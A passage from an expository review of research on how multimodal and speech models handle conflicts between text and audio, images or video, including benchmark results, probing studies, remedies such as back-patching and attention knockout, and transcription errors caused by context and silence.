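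The researchers' remedy, back-patching, runs the model twice. In the first run, they save the vectors at the recording's positions from a late layer. In the second, they write those vectors into an early layer at the same positions, so the later layers receive a more fully processed version of the speech. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that matched the recording rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. When the recording and transcript agreed, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy barely changed.

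Cho and colleagues treat 50% as the balanced result because their prompt doesn't specify which source to follow. That is a useful reference for measuring bias, but a model that guessed would also reach it, and a user who wants the recording's answer needs the model to give it far more than 50% of the time.

The gains also depended on choosing suitable layers for each language and type of edit. With one pair of layers for all of them, the average gain in Qwen2-Audio fell to 6 points, and English got 4 points worse. With natural instead of synthetic voices, Qwen2-Audio gained 13 points and Ultravox only 2. In Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, back-patching raised the figure by 16 points to 64%, but the researchers tested it only in English.

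### Where tone of voice loses its influence

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* examines conflicts between text and audio over how someone sounds. A prompt might pair the claim "The speaker's emotion is angry" with a recording of a happy voice and warn that the description and the audio may not match. Other items make false claims about the speaker's gender or sarcasm. On average, the models followed the text on 78% of the mismatched items, or 86% without the sarcasm items. The study presents this as an average over six models, but the calculation leaves out one of them, SALMONN.

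All of the internal evidence comes from Qwen2-Audio. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the thirteenth layer of the audio encoder onward. The information was still present at the adapter's output, where the language model receives it. This rules out a failure to detect the speaker's gender, but a probe can't show how the model uses that information. The evidence that the model detects emotion is weaker, because it recognized only 54.1% of emotions from the recording alone.

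Attempts to strengthen the audio did little to reduce text dominance. Back-patching closed at most 12% of the gap between the two answers. Multiplying the audio vectors by up to three left text dominance unchanged, and multiplying them by five ruined the model's performance.

They also repeated back-patching on the kind of task it was designed for, using 300 of Billa's English items in new synthetic voices. The share of answers that matched the recording rose from 20.7% to 21.3%, with 14 answers corrected and 12 spoiled. They compare this with the 16-point gain that Cho and colleagues report, but that figure is an average across eight languages, and the gain for English was 10 points. The replication's 95% interval reaches only 4 points, which is still below the English figure. The researchers attribute the failure to the settings and voices rather than to an error in the original study.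 Even so, back-patching isn't ready for use if it stops working with a different speech synthesizer.

Weakening the text worked better. The researchers did this with attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from attending to the false claim. Blocking only the position that produces the answer had almost no effect, because the model had already copied the claim's content into the positions for the question and the options, and the answer position could get it from there. Blocking every position after the claim raised the share of correct answers from 0% to 53.3% for emotion and from 6.7% to 71.7% for gender, but it also reduced the model's basic ability at the emotion task from 100% to 36.7%.

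A narrower block did less damage. While the model wrote a free-form description, the researchers blocked attention to the claim only in layers 10 to 21. The share of descriptions that repeated the false label fell from 100% to 37.5% for emotion and 43.3% for gender. On items where the claim was true, accuracy rose. On items with no recording, where the claim was the only evidence, it stayed the same, so the block hadn't simply deleted the claim. The samples were small, and the 95% intervals run from 21% to 57% and from 27% to 61%. (The abstract says that blocking helps only with free-form answers, but the gains from blocking every later position came from multiple-choice scoring.)

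The finding about the answer position seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found their arbitration heads at that position. The results are compatible if the text's answer spreads through the question in the middle layers and certain heads then read it from there. Pan and colleagues replaced a head's whole output, including anything it had gathered from the question, whereas the knockout cut only the direct link to the claim. Their steering also acted at every position in the prompt. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by applying both methods to one model.

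Both audio studies found that speech reaches the language model, but they support different remedies. Cho and colleagues strengthened the recording, while the tone-of-voice study succeeded only by weakening the text. Each remedy may suit the kind of conflict it was tested on, because spoken words eventually take a form similar to written words inside the model, and tone of voice may not.

### The drift towards text near the output

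In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a small model built on Qwen3-0.6B that judges whether someone feels positive or negative from their words, voice and face. On four collections of video clips, it was right 90% to 98% of the time when the three sources agreed, but only 17% to 59% of the time when the words suggested the wrong answer and the voice or face suggested the right one. Without the words, the same model got 63% to 87% of those conflicts right.

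To see where the words take over, the researchers compared the model's internal state for the full input, $h_{\text{full}}$, with its state for the text alone, $h_{\text{text}}$. They first subtracted the state for an input with no content, $h_{\text{none}}$, because the fixed prompt would otherwise make all the states look alike:

$$\rho_{\text{text}} = \cos\big(h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{none}},\ h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{none}}\big).$$

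A value of 1 means that the two differences point in the same direction. Depending on the data, average alignment with the text rose from 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two thirds of the layers to between 0.68 and 0.81 over the last third, while alignment with the face fell. Wang and colleagues call this dominant-modality collapse. When they removed the text, the state aligned with the voice instead, so the collapse isn't specific to language.

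This evidence is correlational, and the researchers state that the measure doesn't capture causal contribution. Layers near the output mostly encode the coming answer, so a model about to give the text's answer would show high alignment with the text regardless of what caused its choice. Alignment was also about as high when the sources agreed. The study's better causal evidence comes from a simpler comparison, in which removing the text restored many correct answers.

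### Explanations from training

One explanation is that training data contains few conflicts. Captions usually match their pictures, so a model can do well in training by using the caption alone. Figures from Wang and colleagues are loosely consistent with this explanation.

| Collection | Conflicts among training clips | Share (%) | Accuracy on test conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | 68 of 16,326 | 0.4 | 16.7 |
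| CMU-MOSI | 55 of 1,284 | 4.3 | 22.2 |
| CH-SIMS | 105 of 1,368 | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| CH-SIMSv2 | 148 of 2,722 | 5.4 | 59.4 |

Accuracy is lowest on the two collections with the fewest conflicts. But those two are also the only ones in English, and a set of small models labeled their conflicts, while people labeled the conflicts in the two Chinese collections. With only four collections and so many differences between them, it isn't possible to conclude that rare conflicts cause the low accuracy.

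Changing the training is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Giving conflicts more weight in training raised accuracy on them from 21.7% to 24.4% on CMU-MOSI but lowered it from 58.6% to 52.3% on CH-SIMSv2. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method called CoVeR, which trains the model to judge each source separately and doesn't train the combined judgment on clips where the voice or face confidently contradicts the words. Accuracy on conflicts rose from 38.7% to 47.7% on CH-SIMS, but that test has only 31 conflicts, and the gain was less than one point on the 73 in CH-SIMSv2. Billa's retraining of Ultravox also changed how often it followed text, but the effect of later training doesn't show what originally produced the preference.

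A second explanation is that models learn one modality faster and then neglect the rest. In 2022, Huang, Lin and colleagues proved that modalities trained together in a simplified network can compete, so that the network learns useful features from some but not others. In a model built around a language model, text has a large head start because the language model learns from text before images or sound are added.

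Text may also be easier to learn from. On CMU-MOSI, a classifier's predictions from the words alone had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct scores, compared with 0.18 for the voice and 0.09 for the face. A model that minimizes its average error on such data should rely mainly on the words. On another dataset, IEMOCAP, the face was nearly as informative as the words (0.63 and 0.65), and the same kind of model got 54.0% of the conflicts right, more than twice its score on CMU-MOSI. This evidence is also only correlational. None of these studies ran a causal test, which would train otherwise identical models while varying how early or how clearly each modality appears.

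The third explanation is how certain a model is about each source for a given question. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) measured models' uncertainty when they answered from the image alone and from the text alone. The more uncertain a model was about one source relative to the other, the less often it followed that source. But models didn't always follow the source they were more certain about, so the study also includes an inherent preference, which is the source a model favors when it is equally uncertain about both. For example, a model that follows the image only when it is much more certain about the image has an inherent preference for text.

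The blur experiment gives this explanation causal support, because only the sharpness of the photograph changed, while the text and the question stayed the same. But blur also removes detail that the model might use in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that uncertainty itself drives the switch. Relative uncertainty also can't easily explain the whole preference for text. Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer about equally often from the image alone (84.35%) and from the false text alone (87.30%), but when it had both, it followed the text far more often than the image. Accuracy is only a rough measure of certainty, but such a small gap suggests that much of this model's preference for text is inherent. The first two explanations concern where such a preference comes from.

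## Whether models notice and report the contradiction

A model that follows one source can still tell the user that the other disagrees. To do so unprompted, it has to represent the mismatch in its activations, and that has to affect what it writes. Researchers can look for a trace of the mismatch inside the model, ask the model directly whether its inputs agree, or ask an ordinary question and check whether it mentions the mismatch. A model can succeed at one of these tests and fail another. In Tri-PvP, for example, Gemma 4 rarely acknowledged three-way conflicts, but it wasn't asked whether the sources agreed.

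### False details in questions about films

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced IMAVB, a set of 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long. Each clip has four questions, two about what is visible and two about what is audible. One question in each pair describes the scene correctly, and the other contains one false detail.

One clip shows a man in a maroon polo shirt and a woman in a red dress. The true question mentions the maroon shirt and asks what colour the woman's dress is. The options are black, blue, white, red, "the visual detail in the question is incorrect" and the same statement about an audio detail. The right answer is red. The false question is identical except that the shirt is described as blue, so the right answer is that the visual detail is incorrect.

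A model that still answers "red" has identified the dress correctly but hasn't pointed out the mistake about the shirt, even though it had a way to do so. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the scene, and a user who had merely misremembered the shirt might be happy with the reply.

The table gives percentages for some of the models, with the rejection options always last.

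| Model | True visual questions, correct | True audio questions, correct | False visual details rejected | False audio details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio ones. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more, but they answered only about half the true questions correctly. Some of those errors are ordinary mistakes, such as naming the wrong colour, but Nguyen and colleagues report that both models chose the rejection options too often.

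The zeros for audio are partly due to the position of the last option. When the researchers shuffled the options, Video-SALMONN-2 rejected 15.9% of false audio details, while Qwen3-Omni's rejection rate for false visual details fell to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results changed much less. False audio details may also be harder to check, because they often concern something abstract, such as the mood of the music, rather than something concrete, such as the colour of a shirt.

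### Asking the model outright

In another version of the test, the prompt repeated the question and asked whether the question's description of the scene was true or false, so the rate at which each model rejected true descriptions is 100% minus its accuracy on them. A further version also asked for a short explanation. The table gives percentages for the visual questions.

| Model | False rejected, verdict only | True rejected, verdict only | False rejected, with explanation | True rejected, with explanation |
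|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 34.8 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| OmniVinci | 32.0 | 23.4 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.8 | 4.6 | 92.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57.8 | 36.6 | 90.6 | 76.6 |

Qwen2.5-Omni accepted nearly every description when it gave only a verdict and rejected nearly every one when it also had to explain. In both cases, it was poor at telling true descriptions from false ones. Qwen3-Omni did this best, rejecting false descriptions about 21 percentage points more often than true ones, but it still rejected more than a third of the true ones. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since it also asked whether the scene "actually appears", and a scene arguably does appear even if its description gets one shirt wrong.

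Nguyen and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt does little to fix the failure, which is true of most of the models but not all. With the original six options, a warning that the description might be wrong raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rejection of false visual details from 16.0% to 40.8%, while its accuracy on true visual questions fell by only 6 points. The same warning raised OLA's rejection rate only from 6.8% to 10.6%.

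Models can also give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. In the version with explanations, MiniCPM-o 2.6 did this in 33.2% of all replies, compared with 1.9% for Qwen3-Omni. The judge was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the questions, so these figures are approximate.

### What the probes recover

To look for a trace of the mismatch inside the open models, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the last position of the prompt. The probe had to tell questions with a false detail from true ones, and the researchers tested it on clips that it hadn't seen in training. The highest accuracy on visual details was 86.0%, for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had rejected only 16.0% of them. (Baichuan-Omni-1.5 reached 99.3%, but the signal peaked in its second layer, which is suspiciously early for a comparison between a film and a question. The researchers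 leave it out of some of their analysis.)

Two baselines make the 86% less impressive. Each visual probe had 500 false questions and 1,000 true ones, so always answering "true" would score about 67%, if the figures are plain accuracy. More importantly, a classifier given only the text of the question, without the film, reached 73.4%. This is possible because a language model generated the false details, which can follow recognizable patterns. For example, if it often used blue as the replacement colour, the word "blue" would suggest that a question was false. The probed model's activations also encode the question's wording, so a probe could rely on the same patterns without using any information about the film.

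Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed the part of the activations that could predict a numerical summary of the question's text, and trained the probe again. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell to 77.7%. On 1,500 questions, the probe would get about 1,290 right before the removal and 1,166 after it, compared with 1,101 using the words alone, so it kept only about a third of its advantage over the words. Across the seven models other than Baichuan, the probe beat the words alone by 3 to 7 points on visual details. On audio details, it scored below the words' 71.4% for all seven.

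There is some evidence that the models register false visual details, but little that they register false audio ones. Even the visual margin may not come from the film. The text summary that the researchers removed predicted false details less well than individual words did (66.8% against 73.4%), so clues from single words could have remained. A further test would be to keep the question fixed and swap the film for an unrelated one. If the probe still gave the same answers, they would be coming from the question.

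The models' final scores for the six options also weakly reflected the mismatch. The seven models that rarely rejected anything ranked the correct rejection second on 23.0% of the false questions, compared with 15.2% of the matching true ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models' main problem is acting on the mismatch rather than encoding it. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the models make poor use of a weak signal. Training a probe to read that signal takes hundreds of labelled examples, and the models barely separated true from false when asked directly.

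### Feeding the signal back into the answer

The researchers then used a probe to change the answers. This works on logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each option. A small neural network, trained on a quarter of the questions, estimates the probability $P$ that a question contains a false detail. The method then raises the logit $L$ of both rejection options. Leaving out a correction for a model's habit of preferring one rejection option to the other, the new logit is

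$$L' = L + \sigma\big(\gamma(P^{p} - \alpha)\big)\,(s\Delta + \delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the lead of the best ordinary answer over the better rejection option, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The researchers tuned the other five quantities for each model. For example, suppose $\gamma = 2$, $p = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $\delta = 5$, and "red" leads by 4. If $P$ is 0.9, the boost is 0.69 × 9, or about 6.2, and the model rejects the question. If $P$ is 0.1, the boost is 0.31 × 9, or about 2.8, and "red" stays ahead. If $P$ is still 0.1 but "red" leads by only 2, the boost is about 2.2, and the model rejects the question even though the probe's output indicates that it is probably true.

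The method's main drawback is that it lowers accuracy on true questions. Across the eight open models, rejection of false details rose from 11% to 54% on average, while accuracy on true questions fell from 65% to 52%. When the researchers limited the loss on true questions to 3 points per model, rejection of false details reached only 29%. They acknowledge that in seven of the models, the method makes rejection more likely rather than improving the model's understanding of the film. The eighth, Qwen3-Omni, improved on both kinds of question because the correction reduced its overuse of one rejection option.

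The method also has the same weakness as the probe. If part of the signal comes from the style of the false details, the method would help less with questions that people wrote. Steering the arbitration heads, by contrast, changes which source a model follows but doesn't make it report the conflict.

### Captions that contradict photographs

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested whether models report a conflict between a photograph and its caption. A language model changed one object or attribute in each caption, such as turning a snowboarder into a skier, and wrote a question about it. People checked all 1,289 test items. The multiple-choice version offers the photograph's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer and the correct option, "Conflicting information – cannot answer". In the open-ended version, models reply in their own words. The table gives the percentage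 of conflicts that each model reported.

| Model | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two strongest models usually reported the conflict even when no answer option suggested it. GPT-5 scored lower when answering in its own words, mostly because of empty replies. The smaller proprietary models and Qwen3-VL did better without the options, which is surprising, since an option that mentions a conflict should prompt a model to consider one. Perhaps they treated the multiple-choice question as a search for the best concrete answer. When GPT-4.1 mini missed a conflict in the multiple-choice version, it usually chose the answer that matched the photograph.

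These scores come only from contradictory pairs, so a model that always reported a conflict would score 100%. InstructBLIP, an older open model, reported 63.9% of the conflicts in the multiple-choice version, far more than much newer open models did. It may have been better at spotting conflicts, or it may have been more likely to choose that option whether or not there was a conflict.

After LoRA training on about 15,000 quality-checked examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B reported 76.9% of the conflicts in its own words, up from none, while its accuracy on consistent pairs fell only from 92.8% to 91.2%. Training on 30,000 unchecked examples raised detection to just 51.8%. The same procedure produced the training and test conflicts, so the gain may be smaller for contradictions that involve more than one altered word.

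### Product listings with several clues

Some contradictions don't show up in any single detail. A luxury logo and a low price are each unremarkable, but together they suggest a counterfeit. For *CrossCheck-Bench*, Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) inserted conflicts into online shopping material and built 14,690 questions from it. Perception questions test one skill, such as recognizing a brand. Integration questions combine two or three, and reasoning questions require a model to weigh several clues against common sense or a rule.

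The table gives average percentage accuracy for people, the two best of the 13 models and the one with the lowest overall score.

| | Perception | Integration | Reasoning | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 69.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| Ovis2-8B | 61.7 | 66.9 | 54.0 | 60.5 |

(The paper gives 95.2% as the human average, but its scores for the separate tasks average 91.9%.)

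All three models did best on the integration questions, so the averages don't show the steady decline from perception to reasoning that Tian and colleagues describe. Reasoning was the hardest level for people as well. GPT-4.1 trailed people by about 16 points on perception and 19 on reasoning, so much of its deficit was already present on questions that didn't require it to put clues together.

Comparing related tasks gives better evidence that combining clues is hard. GPT-4.1 scored 98.1% on a task that required it to find an item, recognize it and read the text on it. It scored 65.4% on a related task that also required it to compare attributes across several images and apply a rule.

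Training on 500 examples raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 63.5% on numerical questions and from 49.1% to 49.5% on questions about rules. CLASH used about thirty times as many examples, so training on more data may still help more. A two-step prompting method did slightly better, reaching 65.3% on numerical questions and 53.5% on questions about rules. In this method, the model explains its answer, then answers again using that explanation and a copy of the image with the parts it mentioned marked.

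### Mismatched sound in long videos

In *AVID*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted mismatched sound into videos averaging almost four minutes. A man might speak with a woman's voice, or a triathlon might have the soundtrack of a cooking lesson. The eight types of mismatch include speech that is up to three seconds early or late. The prompt defines all eight and asks whether the video contains any, so the test measures what models report when told what to look for. Annotators agreed substantially on the labels.

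Half of the benchmark's short clips contain a mismatch, and three quarters of its full videos contain at least one. The table gives percentages. Overlap is the time shared by the interval the model marks and the true interval, divided by the total time the two cover together.

| Model | Short clips, correct | Full videos, correct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7 | 84.9 | 26.2 |
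| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 81.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6 | 75.3 | 9.1 |
| Arc-Hunyuan-Video | 41.6 | 52.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, after training | 61.3 | 78.2 | 36.1 |

A model that always answered "yes" would get 75% of the full videos right, so Qwen3-Omni's 75.3% is no evidence that it detects contradictions. The largest version of Video-SALMONN-2 had the lowest score on full videos, 25.0%, which is what a model would get by always answering "no". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only about 20 points above guessing on the short clips and 10 above a constant "yes" on the full videos.

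Training helped Qwen3-Omni much more with locating mismatches than with detecting them. Its overlap score quadrupled, passing Gemini's, but the score covers only videos in which the model had correctly detected a mismatch. The gain on short clips may also be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 55.7% instead of 52.6%.

Some of these mismatches are also normal in edited video. Filmmakers put cheerful music over sad scenes, and dubbing gives actors other people's voices. Outside the benchmark, a system that flagged every such case would raise many unwanted warnings.

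### Missed conflicts and false alarms

A detector can catch more conflicts simply by issuing more warnings. Let $h$ be the share of real conflicts that it reports, $f$ the share of consistent inputs on which it gives a false alarm, and $\pi$ the share of all inputs that conflict. The share of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a picture agency runs the retrained LLaVA over 10,000 captioned photographs, 100 of them with a wrong caption. At the rate it achieved on CLASH, the model would catch 77 of the wrong captions and miss 23. Its error rate on consistent pairs was 8.8%. If all of those errors were false alarms, the worst case, it would also flag about 870 of the 9,900 correct captions, and only 8% of its warnings would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong captions, 90% of its warnings would be right.

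A stricter setting might catch half of the wrong captions and flag 1% of the correct ones. The agency would get 50 correct warnings and 99 false ones, but would miss 50 wrong captions instead of 23. With Qwen2.5-Omni's rates from the version of IMAVB in which models were asked for explanations, it would get 92 correct warnings and about 8,160 false ones, so checking the flagged captions would be hardly better than checking captions at random.

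Even the first calculation is optimistic, because every question in CLASH points to the altered detail. The agency wouldn't know which detail, if any, was wrong, so it would have to ask about each one. With ten details per caption and an independent 8.8% chance of a false alarm on each, about 60% of the correct captions would produce at least one false alarm.

The best setting depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed conflict causes a loss of $M$ and checking a false alarm causes a loss of $C$, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a conflict is above $C/(C+M)$. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless check, that threshold is about 2%, and even the detector whose warnings are right 8% of the time would be worth using, provided that reviewers kept reading warnings that were usually wrong. Applying the rule to single cases requires a probability estimate that rises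 when the sources disagree. The models' own confidence may not be suitable, since in OMD-Bench it barely changed when the researchers replaced the evidence.

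## Transcription and spoken records

Errors in a transcript are easy to miss because people usually read the transcript instead of listening to the recording. Someone who reads "three milligrams" in a medical note would have to play the audio to learn that the doctor said "five", and a busy reader has no reason to do that when the sentence looks right. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at the University of California, Davis left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. Many of those notes may have been correct, but the lack of edits doesn't show whether anyone checked them.

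### Correct words that barely depend on the sound

Even an accurate transcript doesn't prove that the model used the recording. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, ran a kind of swap test on single words. They replaced one word's stretch of audio with silence and measured how much less probable the word became. For a word made of $K$ tokens, the acoustic contribution is

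$$\text{AEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde{x})},$$

where $b_t$ is one of the word's tokens, $b_{<t}$ is the correct text before it, $x$ is the original recording and $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one. Suppose a speaker says "blood pressure", and the model gives "pressure" a probability of 0.96 with the sound and 0.60 without it. The ratio is 1.6, so hearing the word added little. Sailor and colleagues call the contribution low when the ratio is 2 or less.

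The researchers tested six recognizers on three collections of speech. Of the single words each recognizer transcribed correctly, between 33.1% (Audio Flamingo Next) and 48.7% (MERaLiON-3) had a low contribution. When the recognizers transcribed the edited recordings freely, they still wrote the missing word 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the collection, for the fifth of words with the lowest contribution, and about 1% of the time for the fifth with the highest. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this difference. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest errors of the six but had the second-highest share of low-contribution words.

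People also fill in predictable words, so doing it isn't a fault in itself. The neighbouring audio can also carry traces of a word, so these recognizers weren't necessarily guessing from text alone. The risk comes when the speaker says something unexpected, such as an unusual dose, and the sound is unclear.

### How context helps and misleads

A recognizer writes a transcript one token at a time, choosing each token from the audio and the text so far. With context, it computes

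$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, z),$$

where $z$ is extra material such as a list of names, the earlier turns of a conversation or a patient's record. This helps most with rare words. A recognizer that has seldom met a surname in training will probably write a common word that sounds similar, unless the surname is on a list.

*LOGIC* (Wang, Xue and Li, 2026) describes one way to use such a list. At each step, the method adds a bonus $\lambda$ to the logit of any token that continues a listed name, which multiplies that token's odds by $e^{\lambda}$. Suppose that, from the sound alone, the recognizer rates "mirror" 1.3 times as likely as the listed name "Mira", and each is a single token. A bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of "Mira" by about 1.5, so the recognizer writes the name. This corrects the transcript if the speaker said "Mira", but introduces an error if the speaker said "mirror".

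Longer names create another problem, because a recognizer that has received bonuses for "Alex" may go on to write "Alexander" even though the speaker said "algorithm". *LOGIC* therefore offsets those bonuses with a penalty when a token doesn't continue a partly matched name. On recordings from 11 countries and regions, a bonus of 0.4 reduced errors in people's names by 9% on average and added about 0.3 false names per 100 utterances. A bonus of 1.0 reduced errors by 17%, but the paper doesn't report the rate of false names for that setting, where they are most likely.

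What a model has already transcribed can affect how it transcribes later speech. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, processes a long recording in 30-second windows and can use its text from one window as context for the next. This can keep the spelling of a name consistent, but it can also carry an error forward.

### Tests with wrong or irrelevant context

These tests mostly report the word error rate,

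$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. Because a model can insert any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%.

*IndicContextEval* (Joshi, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 56 hours of speech in eight Indian languages, with seven levels of context. At one level, the prompt listed 20 to 30 specialist terms from the speaker's subject, some of which might not occur in the recording. At another, the terms came from an unrelated subject, such as medical terms for a talk about robotics. The table compares the error percentages for these lists with those for a prompt that only named the language.

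| Model | All words, no list | All words, relevant list | All words, unrelated list | Specialist terms, no list | Specialist terms, relevant list | Specialist terms, unrelated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 28.6 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 23.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.9 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| Sarvam Audio | 16.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemma-3N | 38.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 36.3 |

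A relevant list of terms helped every model transcribe specialist terms, and an unrelated list did little harm to three of the four. The unrelated list raised the error rate of the fourth, Gemma-3N, from 38.7% to 48.0%, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to blind reliance on the listed terms. That explanation seems doubtful, because Gemma-3N also got worse overall with the relevant list and did worst of all (52.2%) with a short block of facts about the recording and no list. It seems to transcribe badly with many kinds of added text, and 13.2% of its transcripts with the relevant list contained severe repetitions or inventions.

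The good results with unrelated lists are also less reassuring than they look. Few medical terms sound like words used in a talk about robotics, so the models were unlikely to insert them by mistake. A list of patients with similar surnames would be a harder test. The error rate for specialist terms also counts only terms the speaker used and the model got wrong, not terms the model added.

Unlike *IndicContextEval*, *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) separates words on the list from words off it. It tests five systems, giving each one the rare words in the current utterance, up to 250 decoys (rare words from other utterances), or both. The next table shows the results on recordings of company earnings calls. Each cell gives the percentage error rate for the rare words, then the rate for all other words.

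| System | No list | Right words | Right words and 250 decoys | 250 decoys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 18.7 / 12.7 | 11.7 / 12.5 | 11.9 / 12.6 | 22.0 / 13.0 |
| Whisper, method B | 18.7 / 12.7 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 11.2 / 13.5 | 29.0 / 13.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6 / 13.4 | 11.3 / 12.7 | 15.7 / 12.8 | 20.0 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8 / 21.3 | 13.1 / 19.1 | 18.4 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 17.3 |
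| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6 / 15.5 | 9.4 / 12.2 | 16.4 / 12.2 | 22.6 / 12.8 |

A perfect list cut errors in rare words by 37% to 62%, and in most systems it had little effect on other words. But real lists are rarely perfect, and the last column shows the error rates when the list omits the word the speaker used. Method B adds each listed item to Whisper's vocabulary, so the recognizer can write a whole name in one step. With only decoys on the list, its error rate for rare words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%, and Huber and Waibel report that most of the errors decoys added were insertions. Method A first predicts whether anything on the list is relevant, and its rate rose only to 22.0%.

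The other three systems, which take the list as part of a prompt, had a different weakness. Decoys alone didn't raise their error rates, but decoys beside the right words cost them much of the list's benefit. They also did better when the right word came near the start of the prompt. (Qwen3-Omni even did better with an irrelevant list than with none, perhaps because a list of business terms indicates the kind of speech to expect.)

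Long descriptions can cause far more transcription errors than lists. In *Towards Deep Contextual Reasoning from Broad Descriptions for ASR with Speech-LLM*, Poncelet and Van hamme (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio the title, description and tags of the online video that each recording came from. Its word error rate rose from 13.1% to 257.6%, or more than two errors for every word spoken. The error rate of the newer Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 8.6% to 12.9%. After training on such descriptions, Qwen2-Audio had a lower error rate with them (9.8%) than a version trained without them (10.2%).

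Poncelet and Van hamme also asked a text-only language model to correct finished transcripts. Its corrections raised the error rate from 9.6% to 14.3%, or to 19.8% when it was also given the description. Without the audio, it couldn't check whether a plausible correction matched what the speaker said. A cascade did well in Billa's test of conflicting transcripts, but it can lose that advantage if it rewrites its own transcript in this way.

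Context in a prompt doesn't always have a visible effect. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered test on oral-history recordings, found no detectable benefit or harm.

### Text invented during silence and noise

Recognizers also write sentences when nobody is speaking. This isn't a conflict between two supplied inputs. The only input is the audio, it contains little or no evidence of words, and what the model has learned about language overrides it. In terms of probability,

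$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) \propto p(\text{audio} \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text}).$$

When the audio is a faint hum, it matches all sentences about equally badly, so the recognizer favors common phrases. A good recognizer would give the empty transcript the highest probability. But as Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, developers usually cut training recordings to the parts with speech, so the training data contains few examples where the correct transcript is empty.

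The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), is now dated. It tested OpenAI's speech recognizer on more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common in speech with long pauses, a frequent symptom of aphasia.

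Later tests used audio without any speech. Their results for one version, Whisper large-v3, vary a great deal:

| Test | Audio | Clips with invented text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Non-speech sounds | 40.3 |
| June 2026 | Non-speech sounds | 86.9 |
| September 2026 | Room tone | 61.9 |
| September 2026 | Music | 97.0 |
| September 2026 | Other non-speech sounds | 89.9 |

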